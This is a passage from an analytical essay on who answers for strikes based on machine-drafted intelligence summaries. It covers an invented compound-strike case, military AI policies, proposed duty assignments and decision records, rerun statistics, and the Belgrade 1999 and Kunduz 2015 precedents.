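| US AI principles, 2020 | Defense Department, as policy | Yes | Apparently in force, subject to the 2026 strategy |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Defense Department, as policy | Probably not, unless the software is part of a weapon | Apparently in force; update overdue |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | Defense Department, as policy | Yes | In force |
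| NSPM-11, June 2026 | US national security agencies | Yes | In force |
| NATO principles, 2021 and 2024 | Member governments, politically | Yes | Current |
| JSP 936, 2024 | UK defence ministry and forces, as policy | Yes | In force |
| Australian policy, March 2026 | Defence department, armed forces and submarine agency | Yes, including frontier models | In force |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nobody in law; endorsing states politically | Yes, it names decision support | Current |
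| REAIM texts, 2023 and 2024 | Nobody in law; endorsing states politically | Yes | Current; a third followed in 2026 |
| UN resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Nobody in law | Yes | Adopted in 2024 and 2025 |

### Where "humans remain responsible" runs out

The AI texts offer little help in deciding who answers for the captain's page. Most of them assign responsibility to a class that includes both the captain and the colonel, such as personnel, commanders or humans. They usually describe the act as "use", but using a model on the compound meant choosing the 40 reports, writing the request, comparing the page with the reports, editing it, forwarding it and approving a strike based on it. None of the texts separates these steps, although comparing the page with the reports is the one that would have revealed the clinic.

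The standard is nearly always "appropriate" care or judgment. Suppose the captain opened ten of the 40 reports. People could disagree about whether that was appropriate and cite the same sentence in support. As for the means to meet the standard, the 2020 principles call for traceable methods, and the Australian policy calls for a traceable link between a system's inputs and outputs. Those help an engineer test the software, but the captain needed the reports themselves and a couple of hours to read them.

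Saying that humans remain responsible therefore rules out blaming the machine, but it does not help anyone decide whether the captain or the colonel is responsible.

An article on The Cove makes the same complaint from inside an army. Its author imagines a commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2.47 a.m. An ally supplied the model, and the ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours watching the target. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer, and has to ask over the radio whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The strike goes well, but only because the commander improvised a sound procedure. The author concludes that the March 2026 policy supplies principles but "does not yet define the operational standard". The claim concerns published doctrine,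 so classified procedures may fill part of the gap, though only for officers who have seen them.

The article proposes five procedures for units to try, some of which suit a written summary better than others. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the origin of the data before the commander approves. A written summary usually has no confidence score, and a score the model gave its own summary would deserve little trust. A second-reader rule is easier to apply to a summary. So is the first question in a script for the legal officer, who asks whether the target is lawful on the verification the staff holds "independent of the AI". In the compound case, unless somebody had read the reports, an honest answer to that question would have been that nobody knew.

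### The case for general wording

Governments have a reason for using flexible wording. American diplomats told UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. A brigade planning a raid over three days has time to read all 40 reports, while a ship under missile attack has no time to read any. If a ministry prescribed a number of minutes for review, the number would be wrong for many of its commands and out of date after a few changes of model. The law of war uses open words such as "feasible" for the same reason, and investigators ask afterwards what a reasonable commander would have done.

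This is a good defence of general wording at the top, but it assumes that somebody further down supplies the detail. An article in The Cove suggests that a defence ministry could do this with a grid that sorts decisions by the phase of targeting, the time available and whether the AI supports a decision, recommends one or also carries it out. Each box would have its own standard. If the ministry leaves the detail to the commands, the commands leave it to the units and the units write nothing down, the captain has no standard to follow and learns of one only when an investigator applies it afterwards.

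### One page of duties for the compound strike

The missing detail for the compound strike fits on a page. The assignment below is invented, like the case. It has a column for each of the four questions, and it gives duties to three people besides the captain and the colonel, because someone has to protect any check.

**Strikes that rely on a machine-drafted summary**

| Person | Act | Standard | Means |
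|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence captain | Compare the page with its sources before sending it up | Open every report, whatever its age. Add each sign of civilians or of a protected use, such as a clinic or school, with the report's number. Sign the page | Three minutes a report, so two hours for 40. Access to all of them. Power to hold the page back |
| Second analyst | Search the same reports for civilians and protected uses | Work without seeing the page. Give the captain a separate list and reread any report on which the two differ | Thirty minutes and the same access |
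| Head of the intelligence section | Secure the captain's time and access | Confirm both before the check starts. If either is missing, appoint somebody who has them | Power to take the captain off other work |
| Legal adviser | Advise whether the target is lawful | Rely on what people have read in the sources, not on the page alone | Direct access to the captain |
| Colonel | Decide on the strike | Approve only a signed page. Shorten the check only in writing, with a reason, and answer for what the shorter check misses | Power to order new imagery or postpone |

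*The head of section renews this assignment whenever the model or its standing instructions change. The unit keeps every signed page.*

With this in force, the captain would have had to open the six-year-old report and write the clinic into the summary. The colonel would then have had to find out whether the clinic was still running and, if so, still protected. If the captain had signed without reading, the captain alone would clearly be in breach. The colonel would be in breach for approving an unsigned page after four minutes, however careless the captain had been.

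Assigning responsibility this way takes a lot of staff time. If each of the 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the Iran campaign had rested on 40 reports, the captain's part of the check alone would have taken at least 2,000 hours, or eight hours each from 250 people. Staffs can do much of this checking early, since they choose fixed sites long before a war. Where they can't, a command can strike fewer targets or accept a shorter check, but under the page's rules one officer must sign for the shorter check.

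### When the named person cannot do the job

Naming a checker can make matters worse if nothing else is provided. Without the fourth column, the captain has a duty on paper but no way to carry it out, and becomes a convenient person to blame.

Time for checking is usually the first thing to run short. A captain with ten minutes can open three of the 40 reports at the pace the page allows. A keyword search is quicker, but a search for "clinic" misses a report that calls the place a dispensary. Sometimes the enemy sets the pace and nobody on the staff is at fault. But Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot plead lack of time if it shortened the time for checking by choosing an AI-enabled method. That is an advocacy group's reading of "feasible", and governments may resist it, but whoever set the deadline is the right person to question about the lack of time.

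Lack of access is harder to notice, because the captain may not know what is missing. Some of the reports may be above the captain's clearance, or may belong to an ally who shares only conclusions, as in the 2.47 a.m. scenario. The set may also be incomplete. In the Minab case, the target database reportedly lacked the analyst's 2019 remark. A better version of the page would have the captain list the databases nobody had searched, so that the colonel could at least see the limits of the check.

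The same thing happens to whole departments. Two Pentagon offices have posts and duties but too few people to carry them out. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, reported on the October audit in *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). It said the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 per cent understaffed, nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and its main coordinating council had not met for months. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing.

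Authority is the hardest of the three to establish through written rules. A captain who finds the clinic may have to oppose a colonel who wants to strike the target and who writes the captain's performance report. The Cove article ends by reminding readers that they can say no, which is true but hard for a junior officer to do. The power to hold the page back helps because the colonel then has to overrule the captain in writing, though this would not stop a determined superior. If CNN's sources are right that senior officers bypassed warnings about old intelligence before Minab, those officers might well have signed a waiver too, but an investigator would now have their signatures.

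## Keeping a record an investigator can use

A signature shows who accepted a page, but not what went into it. If only the forwarded page and the colonel's approval survived from the compound strike, an investigator could not tell whether a language model had written the page. The Pentagon was in that position over the 2024 strikes in Iraq. To judge the two officers, the investigator needs a decision record, which stores the request, sources, model version, output, edits, viewers and reasons for one decision.

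### What the record must hold

| Item | What to store | What it would settle about the compound strike |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Exact wording, author and time | Whether the captain asked only about military activity or favoured recent reports |
| Hidden instructions | The standing text that the unit or vendor adds to every request | Whether somebody else had told the model to ignore old reports |
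| Model version and settings | Name, version, degree of randomness | Which model to test, and how |
| Documents retrieved | Copies of the text that reached the model | Whether the clinic report was in it |
| Full output | Every draft, before anyone edits it | Whether the model or the captain left out the clinic |
| Edits | Each change, with author and time | What the captain's two edits did |
| Viewers | Who opened the page and each report, and for how long | Whether the captain opened the clinic report |
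| Alternatives shown | Other options on the screen, such as waiting for new imagery | Whether the colonel had a visible choice besides striking |
| Decision and reason | The approval, with a reason written before the strike | What the colonel believed about the target and the civilians near it |

Hidden instructions are easy to overlook because officers don't normally see them. If the vendor had used them to make the model prefer reports from the past two years, the captain could have written a faultless request and still received a page that omitted the clinic.

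The record should include copies of the documents, since a link may later lead to a corrected or reclassified version. It should also include the text the model received, which can differ from what the captain attached. Many systems search a collection and give the model only the extracts that best match the request. If the line about the clinic was not in those extracts, no model could have mentioned it.

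A 500-word page takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so the colonel's four minutes of viewing time were enough to read it twice but not to go through 40 reports. The log is good evidence that an officer did not open a report. It is poor evidence that the officer read one, because it measures only how long a window was open, and the officer may have been on the telephone.

Software already produces much of this material but often does not keep it. Jones Walker, a US law firm that advises companies on the subject, warns that much of what an AI tool generates in use is "built to disappear" or is stored somewhere the organisation did not expect.

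### What the rules already require

The three rules on attacks do not expressly require a staff to record how it reached its decision. In the United States, the nearest general duty comes from the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to document their decisions adequately. Under the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a request to an AI model or its output is likely to be a federal record if staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business. The captain's page would probably qualify, because the captain sent it on and the colonel relied on it.

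The model's unedited draft and the request for it have much weaker protection than the finished page. Under the guidance, an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one that staff used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The draft fits that description and the request probably does too, so a unit might lawfully delete both once the captain had finished the page, unless the military's own retention schedule required keeping them longer.

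Logs of what users did can also be lost. A log does not become a federal record just because the system retains it. It does if the agency captures it for an investigation, but by then it may be gone. Some products also let users turn logging off. Unmodified commercial models such as ChatGPT are not federal records either, so the Act does not require anyone to preserve the version the captain used.

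An agency can choose to keep more. For example, the National Archives says an agency might require staff who answer freedom-of-information requests to keep in each case file the prompts they used. A command could adopt the same rule for target files without waiting for Congress.

Congress has so far legislated mainly about AI models rather than individual decisions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 that orders the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses, including their testing and development documents. The framework for these assessments is due in June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. An investigator might learn from them how often a model omits things in tests, but not what the model wrote for the captain.

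Drafts of the 2027 act went further, although the final text may differ. Arms Control Today reported that the Senate committee's version would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would create a repository for failures and near misses. The committee took much of its text from other bills, including the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Kelly. That bill also covers "human operator actions", which could include the captain's edits and the colonel's four minutes, but it requires these records only "to the maximum extent practicable". Its phrase "decision logic" also suits a weapon with written rules better than a language model, for which the useful evidence is the request, the instructions and the sources.

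The House committee's version would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would probably cover the captain's summary. A House Armed Services Committee subcommittee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents. Such a programme could help in judging blame, because a captain elsewhere who caught a missing clinic in time would warn others by reporting it.

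Under the UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), any document made with AI must clearly say so. In the compound case, the colonel would therefore have known that a model had helped to write the page. Where an AI gives an operator "advice", staff should also identify other sources of information and where they came from. The directive uses "must" for duties and "should" for recommendations. It also requires "auditable evidence" behind each organisation's annual statement of ethical assurance, but an organisation could meet that requirement without keeping any requests or outputs.

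The Australian Department of Defence requires reviews after incidents, but its policy does not list the material reviewers should have. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets standards for Australia's civilian departments, includes a more useful question in its assessment form about what records an agency will keep of the decision-maker's reasoning. The defence policy has no equivalent question, and Brookes's *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported that the government's first policy on AI use exempted defence and intelligence agencies. In June 2026, The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* listed auditable decision support for high-stakes outputs among the measures still needed.

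The word "traceable" in the Australian policy is part of the difficulty. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* calls the standard unachievable for electronic-warfare systems that learn in the field. The complaint is fair if traceability means explaining every output. Storing a language model's inputs and outputs is much easier, and investigators could have used those records to answer most of the questions about the captain.

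The most detailed logging scheme for language models is still a proposal. In *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo, Solomon proposes requiring an official of at least lieutenant colonel's rank or its equivalent to approve outputs used in strategic or crisis planning, and to log the prompt, the output and a brief justification. The compound strike might not count as strategic or crisis planning. Such a log would have shown whether the model left out the clinic, but not why, because it would not include the hidden instructions or the documents.

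### Why repeating the request is not enough

An investigator with no record of the model's output is unlikely to get an exact copy by submitting the request again, because the model picks its words partly at random. Some systems can reuse the same random numbers, but only if somebody stored them, and even then small differences in how the hardware groups its calculations can change a word.

The sources will also have changed. After a strike that kills civilians, analysts write new reports, correct old entries and attach warnings. A month later, a search of the same collection may find ten documents about the clinic. Repeating the request would then produce a page that mentions the clinic because of information added after the strike.

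The model may no longer be available either. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon began moving its classified work off Anthropic's models. Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September 2026 that about 90 per cent had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. The department now wants several because the leading one changes so often, and he said ChatGPT and Grok have different strengths depending on the mission. Basumallik and colleagues note that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a review of procurement so that new models from several vendors arrive quickly. An entry reading "AI-assisted" is therefore of little use to an investigator, who needs the exact version and a way to run it. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that contracts consider continued access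 to data, algorithms and models. A force could use such a clause to have the supplier keep withdrawn versions for investigations.

### What 50 reruns can show

Suppose that the investigator of the compound strike does have the request, the hidden instructions, the 40 reports as they stood and the same model with the same settings. She runs the request 50 times, and 15 of the pages omit the clinic. The estimated omission rate is 15 divided by 50, or 30 per cent. Fifty runs are a small sample, so she also calculates a range for the true rate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share $\hat p = 0.3$, the number of runs $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, the value for 95 per cent confidence:

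$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.338 \pm 0.133}{1.077}$$

This gives roughly 19 to 44 per cent. If many investigators repeated the exercise, about 95 per cent of the ranges they calculated would contain the true rate. The range accounts only for chance variation between runs, so if she used the wrong version of the model, the true rate for the right one could be anywhere.

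The result is useful evidence about whether the omission was foreseeable. With this request and these reports, omissions were not rare. If the model left out the clinic 30 per cent of the time, a tester who ran the request ten times would have had a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one page without it ($1 - 0.7^{10}$). Even at 19 per cent, the chance would have been 88 per cent. Somebody could have discovered the problem before the strike if they had tested with a file like this one and known what to look for.

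The captain could also have run the request a second time. There was about a 70 per cent chance that the new page would mention the clinic, and comparing two pages takes a few minutes, so it is hard to argue that no further check was feasible. The 70 per cent figure does not prove that the captain knew the risk, because the investigator calculated it only after people had died. What the captain ought to have known also depends on the training and test results that the unit provided.

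The investigator may find a cause by changing one item at a time. If she deletes a phrase favouring recent reports and the number of pages omitting the clinic falls from 15 to one, whoever wrote that phrase greatly increased the risk of omission. If all 50 pages had omitted the clinic, she would suspect the request, the instructions or the search, because chance rarely gives the same result every time.

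None of this establishes what happened in the original run. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a coin. Repeated tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but they leave the result of the next toss as uncertain as before. Repeated tosses also can't show how an earlier toss landed if nobody recorded it.

The gap matters most if only the forwarded page survives and somebody accuses the captain of deleting the clinic. Assume that the model mentions the clinic in 70 per cent of drafts, and that the captain would not have added it to a draft without it. Let $d$ be the probability that the captain would cut the clinic from a draft that included it. Given that the final page has no clinic, the probability that the captain cut it is

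$$\frac{0.7d}{0.3 + 0.7d}.$$

The answer is about 2 per cent if $d$ is 1 per cent, and 54 per cent if $d$ is 50 per cent. The 0.7 and the 0.3 come from the reruns, but $d$ depends on the captain's character and motives, which the reruns don't measure. Even if none of the 50 reruns had omitted the clinic, the Wilson interval would still include omission rates of up to about 7 per cent, so the captain could be innocent. If the draft had been stored, an investigator could settle the accusation by reading it.

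### Does AI leave a better trail than human judgment?

Some writers think AI will make military decisions easier to investigate. Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, because they depend on memory, fear and incomplete information. He argues that AI systems can keep detailed records of the information considered and the options rejected. He adds that such a record is evidence for holding a commander to account, not accountability itself.

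He is right that people leave weak records of how they reach decisions. If the captain had read the 40 reports and written the page alone, an investigator might have only the page and the captain's memory of a busy night. With a full decision record, the investigator could find out in an hour whether the clinic report reached the model and at what step the clinic was left out.

But the benefit comes from the logging, and a unit can log human work too. The 2019 remark about the Minab school survived because an analyst typed it into a digital tool, years before staffs had language models. A log of the model's input would also show only that the clinic report was included, not that it affected the output, so it proves less than the phrase "information considered" suggests. An investigator could at least question an analyst who left out the clinic, whereas a model's explanation may not describe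 what happened.

Replacing people with a model can also remove witnesses. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many planners with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI makes a decision. On balance, an investigator can learn more about what the staff had in front of them from a well-kept AI record, but more about why they set something aside from human planners.

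Secrecy limits the value of either kind of evidence. Almost everything in a targeting file is classified, and the headquarters under investigation usually holds the file. The Minab inquiry shows how long a command and a ministry can withhold a finished document. To make tampering detectable, a unit can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it the same day to an inspector outside the command. The inspector can't learn the file's contents from the code but can later use it to check that the file is the original. The government can still refuse to release the file.

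A large archive is also a target for spies, because the requests in it reveal what a staff is worried about. Solomon proposes a central, encrypted log of everything that language models write for the US military, but separate archives at each command would limit the damage from a single breach. An outside inspector could be given access to them.

The cost of storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. If each of the 40 reports runs to three pages, the set takes up less than half a megabyte. A set for each of the 13,000 targets that officials counted in the Iran campaign would take up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Images and video need far more space, and people have to index, protect and eventually declassify the files. Still, Solomon's minimum of five years may be too short. An analyst made the remark about the Minab school more than six years before the strike,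 so a command that deleted its files after five years could have lost it.

Officers who know that an investigator may read their words will choose them with that in mind. A colonel who has to give a reason may paste in "target verified, low civilian risk" every time, or have a model write it. More seriously, the captain may ask awkward questions by telephone instead of typing them into the system, which keeps them out of the file and makes it less truthful. Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns about a system without fear of reprisal and would model its repository on aviation safety reporting. That could encourage people to admit near misses. The bill would help less after a fatal strike, because the same file may support a disciplinary case.

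Perhaps the worst danger is that a detailed record leads investigators to the wrong person. Software logs the captain's edits and the colonel's approval to the second, but the decisions to buy the model, cut the number of analysts or demand a target list by morning are made in meetings and may leave no entry. Filler uses "moral car washing" to describe how senior leaders can benefit from claims that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, while people below them are held accountable. Solomon's rule that the human approver bears responsibility for a recommendation could have the same effect, even though she wants the record to cover the chain of command.

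A command can reduce this danger by recording in each file the names of those who approved the model for this use, wrote its standing instructions, set the deadline and waived any check. In the compound case, the log would then show that the colonel took four minutes to decide, along with any order that allowed only four.

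## Judging the staff officer who passed on a machine-drafted estimate

With a full decision record, an investigator can find out what the captain did with the page about the compound. Whether the captain did anything wrong depends on what a staff officer vouches for when sending an estimate to a commander.

The captain vouches at least that the statements on the page match their sources. The colonel also relies on the page to include everything that would change the decision, and the page about the compound did not. US officers have long called the ideal "completed staff work", a paper that the commander can approve or reject as it stands. Such a paper saves the commander from repeating the staff's work, so an unchecked page that looks finished is more dangerous than rough notes.

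Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe this duty as owning the problem, which good staff officers treat as if the outcome affected them personally. In a game they describe, held at the US Army War College in July 2025, a team asked a language model for a plan and got one that ignored limits on resources. The team saw the flaw half an hour into play, yet one member still deferred to the plan and said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but the remark is a good example of an officer passing on a judgment that nobody on the staff has made.

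In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, suggests treating language models as junior lieutenants who need constant evaluation. The comparison works for checking, because a sensible captain would not forward a new lieutenant's summary unread. It works less well for blame, because a lieutenant may share the reprimand but nobody can usefully reprimand a model. Either the captain also takes the lieutenant's share of the blame, or nobody does.

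### From a reprimand to a criminal charge

| Form of accountability | What somebody has to show | What it can cost the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative reprimand | Conduct below the expected standard | Promotion, and sometimes the career |
| Dereliction of duty | A duty that the officer knew about or should have known about, and a wilful or negligent failure to perform it | Confinement, with a higher maximum if the failure results in death |
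| False official statement | A false statement that the officer knew was false and made in order to deceive | Dismissal and up to five years' confinement |
| Complicity in a crime | Help towards the crime, given with at least knowledge of it | Up to the penalty for the crime itself |

Dereliction of duty and false official statement are offences under Articles 92 and 107 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. A court-martial can convict an officer of either offence only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. A reprimand, which is a letter from a senior officer, needs much less proof.

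A duty that supports a dereliction charge can come from a regulation, an order, a unit's standing procedure or the custom of the service. A written assignment like the one invented earlier for the compound strike would make the offence much easier to prove. Officers who try to perform a duty but lack the ability are not derelict, which could help a captain whose unit never taught anyone that models leave things out.

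The captain may not have committed the offence of false official statement by forwarding the page, because every sentence on it may be true. It would be a lie, however, to sign a line that says "compared with all 40 reports" without having opened them.

A captain who did not know about the clinic cannot be complicit in an attack on it. If the captain did know, and cut the line so that the colonel would strike, the colonel was deceived and may have committed no crime for the captain to be complicit in. US military law addresses this by treating someone who causes a crime through an innocent person as having committed it.

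### What the services require of machine-drafted text

Published American guidance generally holds the human user responsible for the text. Marine Corps University makes its students, faculty and staff responsible for their own work and for checking AI output, although a school's policy does not bind a headquarters. In the U.S. Army's *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class*, the instructor insists that nothing leave a newsroom until someone has personally signed off on it.

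Army doctrine writers have a stricter practice. "Humans will review every line of what an LLM produces for accuracy," an official named Creed says in the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*. In one case, a model based a test question on an outdated manual, and the user noticed only because they were an expert on the topic. But reviewing every line can miss what the draft leaves out, so the captain could have followed Creed's rule and still sent up a page that didn't mention the clinic.

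Disclosure rules seem to protect the public more than the commander. A Pentagon instruction directs public affairs staff to cite generative AI when they use it to make or edit images, according to the trade site Executive Gov. Under U.S. Army (2025) guidance, some prompts and outputs are official records, which staff must disclose in response to freedom-of-information requests. No published rule covering a whole US service appears to require officers to tell their commander that a model drafted an internal estimate. A British captain would have to, because the UK's defence directive requires a label on any document made with AI. The American captain probably broke no published rule by staying silent, though a local or classified one may exist.

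*Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* proposes that Air Force writers disclose their use of AI, certify that the generated information is accurate, and cite each generated passage. The certification would probably help most, because an officer has to think before signing it, while readers will soon stop noticing labels if staff run everything through a model. For a summary, though, the certification would have to list the sources the officer opened.

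### Belgrade, 1999: a location that nobody questioned

Military staffs passed on bad estimates long before they had language models. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, about 300 metres away.

The CIA had proposed the target on its own, which it did not normally do. Its director, George Tenet, explained the error to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). An intelligence officer had the target's street address but needed coordinates, and worked them out with a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate position. Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the target, and nobody asked about the method. The file contained no warning about it, so reviewers at the US European Command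 and the Joint Staff assumed that the location was right. Tenet called their database check "circular" because it compared the coordinates with an entry that an analyst had made for the same target. The databases also still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996.

One officer did have doubts. He learned of the proposed target by chance, remembered that the arms agency was a block away from it, and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. On 7 May he discovered that the bombing was planned for that night and called again, but the aircraft was already on its way and nobody had taken the problem to a senior manager.

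Eleven months after the embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee. Six others, including a senior official and four managers, received penalties ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. Tenet commended the officer who had raised doubts. *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing* (Dejevsky, 2000) reported that Tenet had told Congress he was ultimately responsible for the intelligence, but that he declined to resign.

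A lawyer for one of the disciplined employees told Dejevsky that the CIA was giving in to political pressure for scapegoats. Another employee sued, arguing that the agency had "falsely blamed" its middle and lower ranks and that his boss could have prevented the bombing by asking people who knew Belgrade (Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001)). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that it was hard to believe so many people had neglected their duties at once (*Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000)).

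The complaint about scapegoats is only partly fair, since managers and a senior official were among those punished. But the reported penalties all fell on CIA staff, although military reviewers had also cleared the target. According to FAIR, a media watchdog summarising a New York Times investigation, the Joint Chiefs never reviewed the target thoroughly.

Before recommending penalties, the CIA's accountability board sent the agency's inspector general a list of questions, now public as the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The board asked how staff normally reviewed such work, whether someone had passed on any uncertainty about the location, and why someone had not told a supervisor about a doubt on the day of the bombing. The same questions are worth asking about the captain. A careful officer can get a location wrong, but presenting a rough estimate as a firm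 one is a separate fault that is usually easier to avoid.

### Kunduz, 2015: a plan that every staff had passed

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship fired for half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). Forty-two people died. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a compound about 400 metres away that US forces believed the Taliban held.

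The staffs had the information they needed to prevent the strike. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the hospital had been on the military's no-strike list of protected sites for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its location by email. One headquarters emailed the location to an officer on the gunship but never checked that he had received it. The aircraft's communications failed, and the message did not arrive in time. During the attack, another headquarters took a call from an MSF employee and asked the crew about their target but did not order them to stop, and they fired for eight more minutes.

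The planning had failed too. A unit on the ground wrote the plan as a set of slides, and the headquarters above it approved them with little work of their own. The investigators recorded that the plan was "fully staffed and legally reviewed", although nobody had compared it with the no-strike list, the source that mattered most.

The investigation identified 16 service members for possible discipline. CENTCOM (2016) reported that General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, took action against 12 of them, with measures from retraining and counselling to letters of reprimand and removal from command. Five of the 16, including one Campbell had already removed, were back in the United States, where their commanders issued further reprimands and admonishments. NPR reported that those disciplined included a two-star general and the special forces commander on the ground (KUER, 2016).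 The military withheld the names, so the public cannot tell how many were staff officers.

None of the 16 faced criminal charges. CENTCOM accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but argued that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. General Joseph Votel, who by then led CENTCOM, said the penalties could lead to "separation from the service" (The Intercept's *Pentagon denies war crimes allegations in Kunduz hospital killings* (2016)). MSF said the penalties were out of proportion to the harm, and John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called them an "insult to the dead" (Bangor Daily News' *Pentagon strike on hospital in Afghanistan not a war crime* (2016)).

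Judging by these two cases, a captain who made an honest mistake should expect a reprimand rather than a trial. Belgrade is the weaker guide because the people punished worked for the CIA and the reported penalties were employment measures.

### Why more reviewers may not help

After an error like this, an organisation often adds another reviewer. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and misses 40 per cent. If three of them work independently, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by the others more likely, the share of errors that all three miss is

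$$0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.064,$$

or 6.4 per cent. That looks like a strong argument for a third signature.

But three people who read only the captain's page are not independent in this sense. They all lack the same 40 reports, and none of them can see what the model left out. Suppose that 30 per cent of the errors in such summaries are omissions that leave no trace in the text, and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the rest. With $n$ people reading only the summary, the share of errors that gets through is

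$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4^{n}.$$

With three readers this share is about 34 per cent, more than five times the first figure, and with ten it is still 30 per cent. If one of the three reads the sources instead and catches 60 per cent of errors of every kind, the share drops to about 16 per cent ($0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.064$). Having one reviewer check the sources therefore catches more errors than adding any number of readers who see only the page.

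A signature can also make the next reviewer less careful. If the second and third reviewers trust the first and each catch only 30 per cent of the errors that reach them, 19.6 per cent of all errors get through even when every error is visible. Something like this seems to have happened in Belgrade, where each group took the previous group's work as settled, and perhaps among the reviewers who kept revalidating the Minab school. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure, but omissions that reviewers cannot see get through whatever the catch rates are.

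A reviewer who knows the place may still catch an omission. The doubter in the Belgrade case relied on his memory of the city, and some CIA employees knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them. A colleague who had driven past the compound might have checked the captain's page better than three more officers without that knowledge.

### Three versions of the captain

If it appears from the log that the captain went through all 40 source reports and overlooked one line, the captain did the duty imperfectly. A reprimand is possible, but a dereliction charge would be weak.

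It is worse if the captain read about the clinic, decided that the six-year-old report was out of date and left the clinic out without comment. Clinics do close, so the guess may have been reasonable, but the colonel needed to know about it because it determined whether anyone would check for a protected building. Investigators of the Kunduz strike called it unreasonable for the gunship's crew to accept the ground commander's description of the people below as hostile after watching them behave normally for over an hour. Similarly, a captain who has read about a clinic cannot rely on a page that omits it. Leaving it out could be negligent dereliction, and the more serious charges become possible if the captain meant to mislead the colonel.

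**The captain did not check them.** If the unit had assigned the check in writing and provided the time, this is a clear breach. Without a written duty, a prosecutor would have to rely on custom, and the defence would ask what other captains in the unit did. If they all forwarded unread summaries and their superiors knew, it would be unfair to punish only the one whose page led to deaths. A reprimand is still likely. To get the higher maximum penalty for neglect that leads to a death, the prosecutor would also have to show that a check would probably have found the clinic and that the colonel would then have held off.

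The captain who reads about the clinic and leaves it out faces graver charges than one who never opens the reports, so a cynical officer might decide it is safer not to look. Disciplining officers who fail to check, as well as those who knew about a problem, removes some of that advantage.

**The captain never had the reports.** The system may have retrieved them from a collection above the captain's clearance and displayed only the finished page. The captain cannot be derelict for not reading documents that were out of reach, and most of the blame moves to whoever assigned the job without providing access. The captain still has a duty to warn the colonel, and the file on the Belgrade target lacked such a warning. One sentence at the top of the page would be enough: "A language model wrote this, and I have not seen the reports." A captain who included it did what the post allowed, provided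 the colonel saw it, but one who left it out could fairly receive a mild reprimand.

### The legal adviser

The First Additional Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders, but the adviser does not approve the strike. An adviser who saw only the captain's page would have relied on the same summary as the other readers.

Lawyers have to rely on the staff for facts, but they can ask who has read the reports. If the captain had falsely claimed to have read them, the adviser would have had a reasonable basis for the advice, and the captain could have been charged with making a false official statement. An adviser who never asked could face a reprimand or professional discipline for careless advice, but complicity would again require knowledge.

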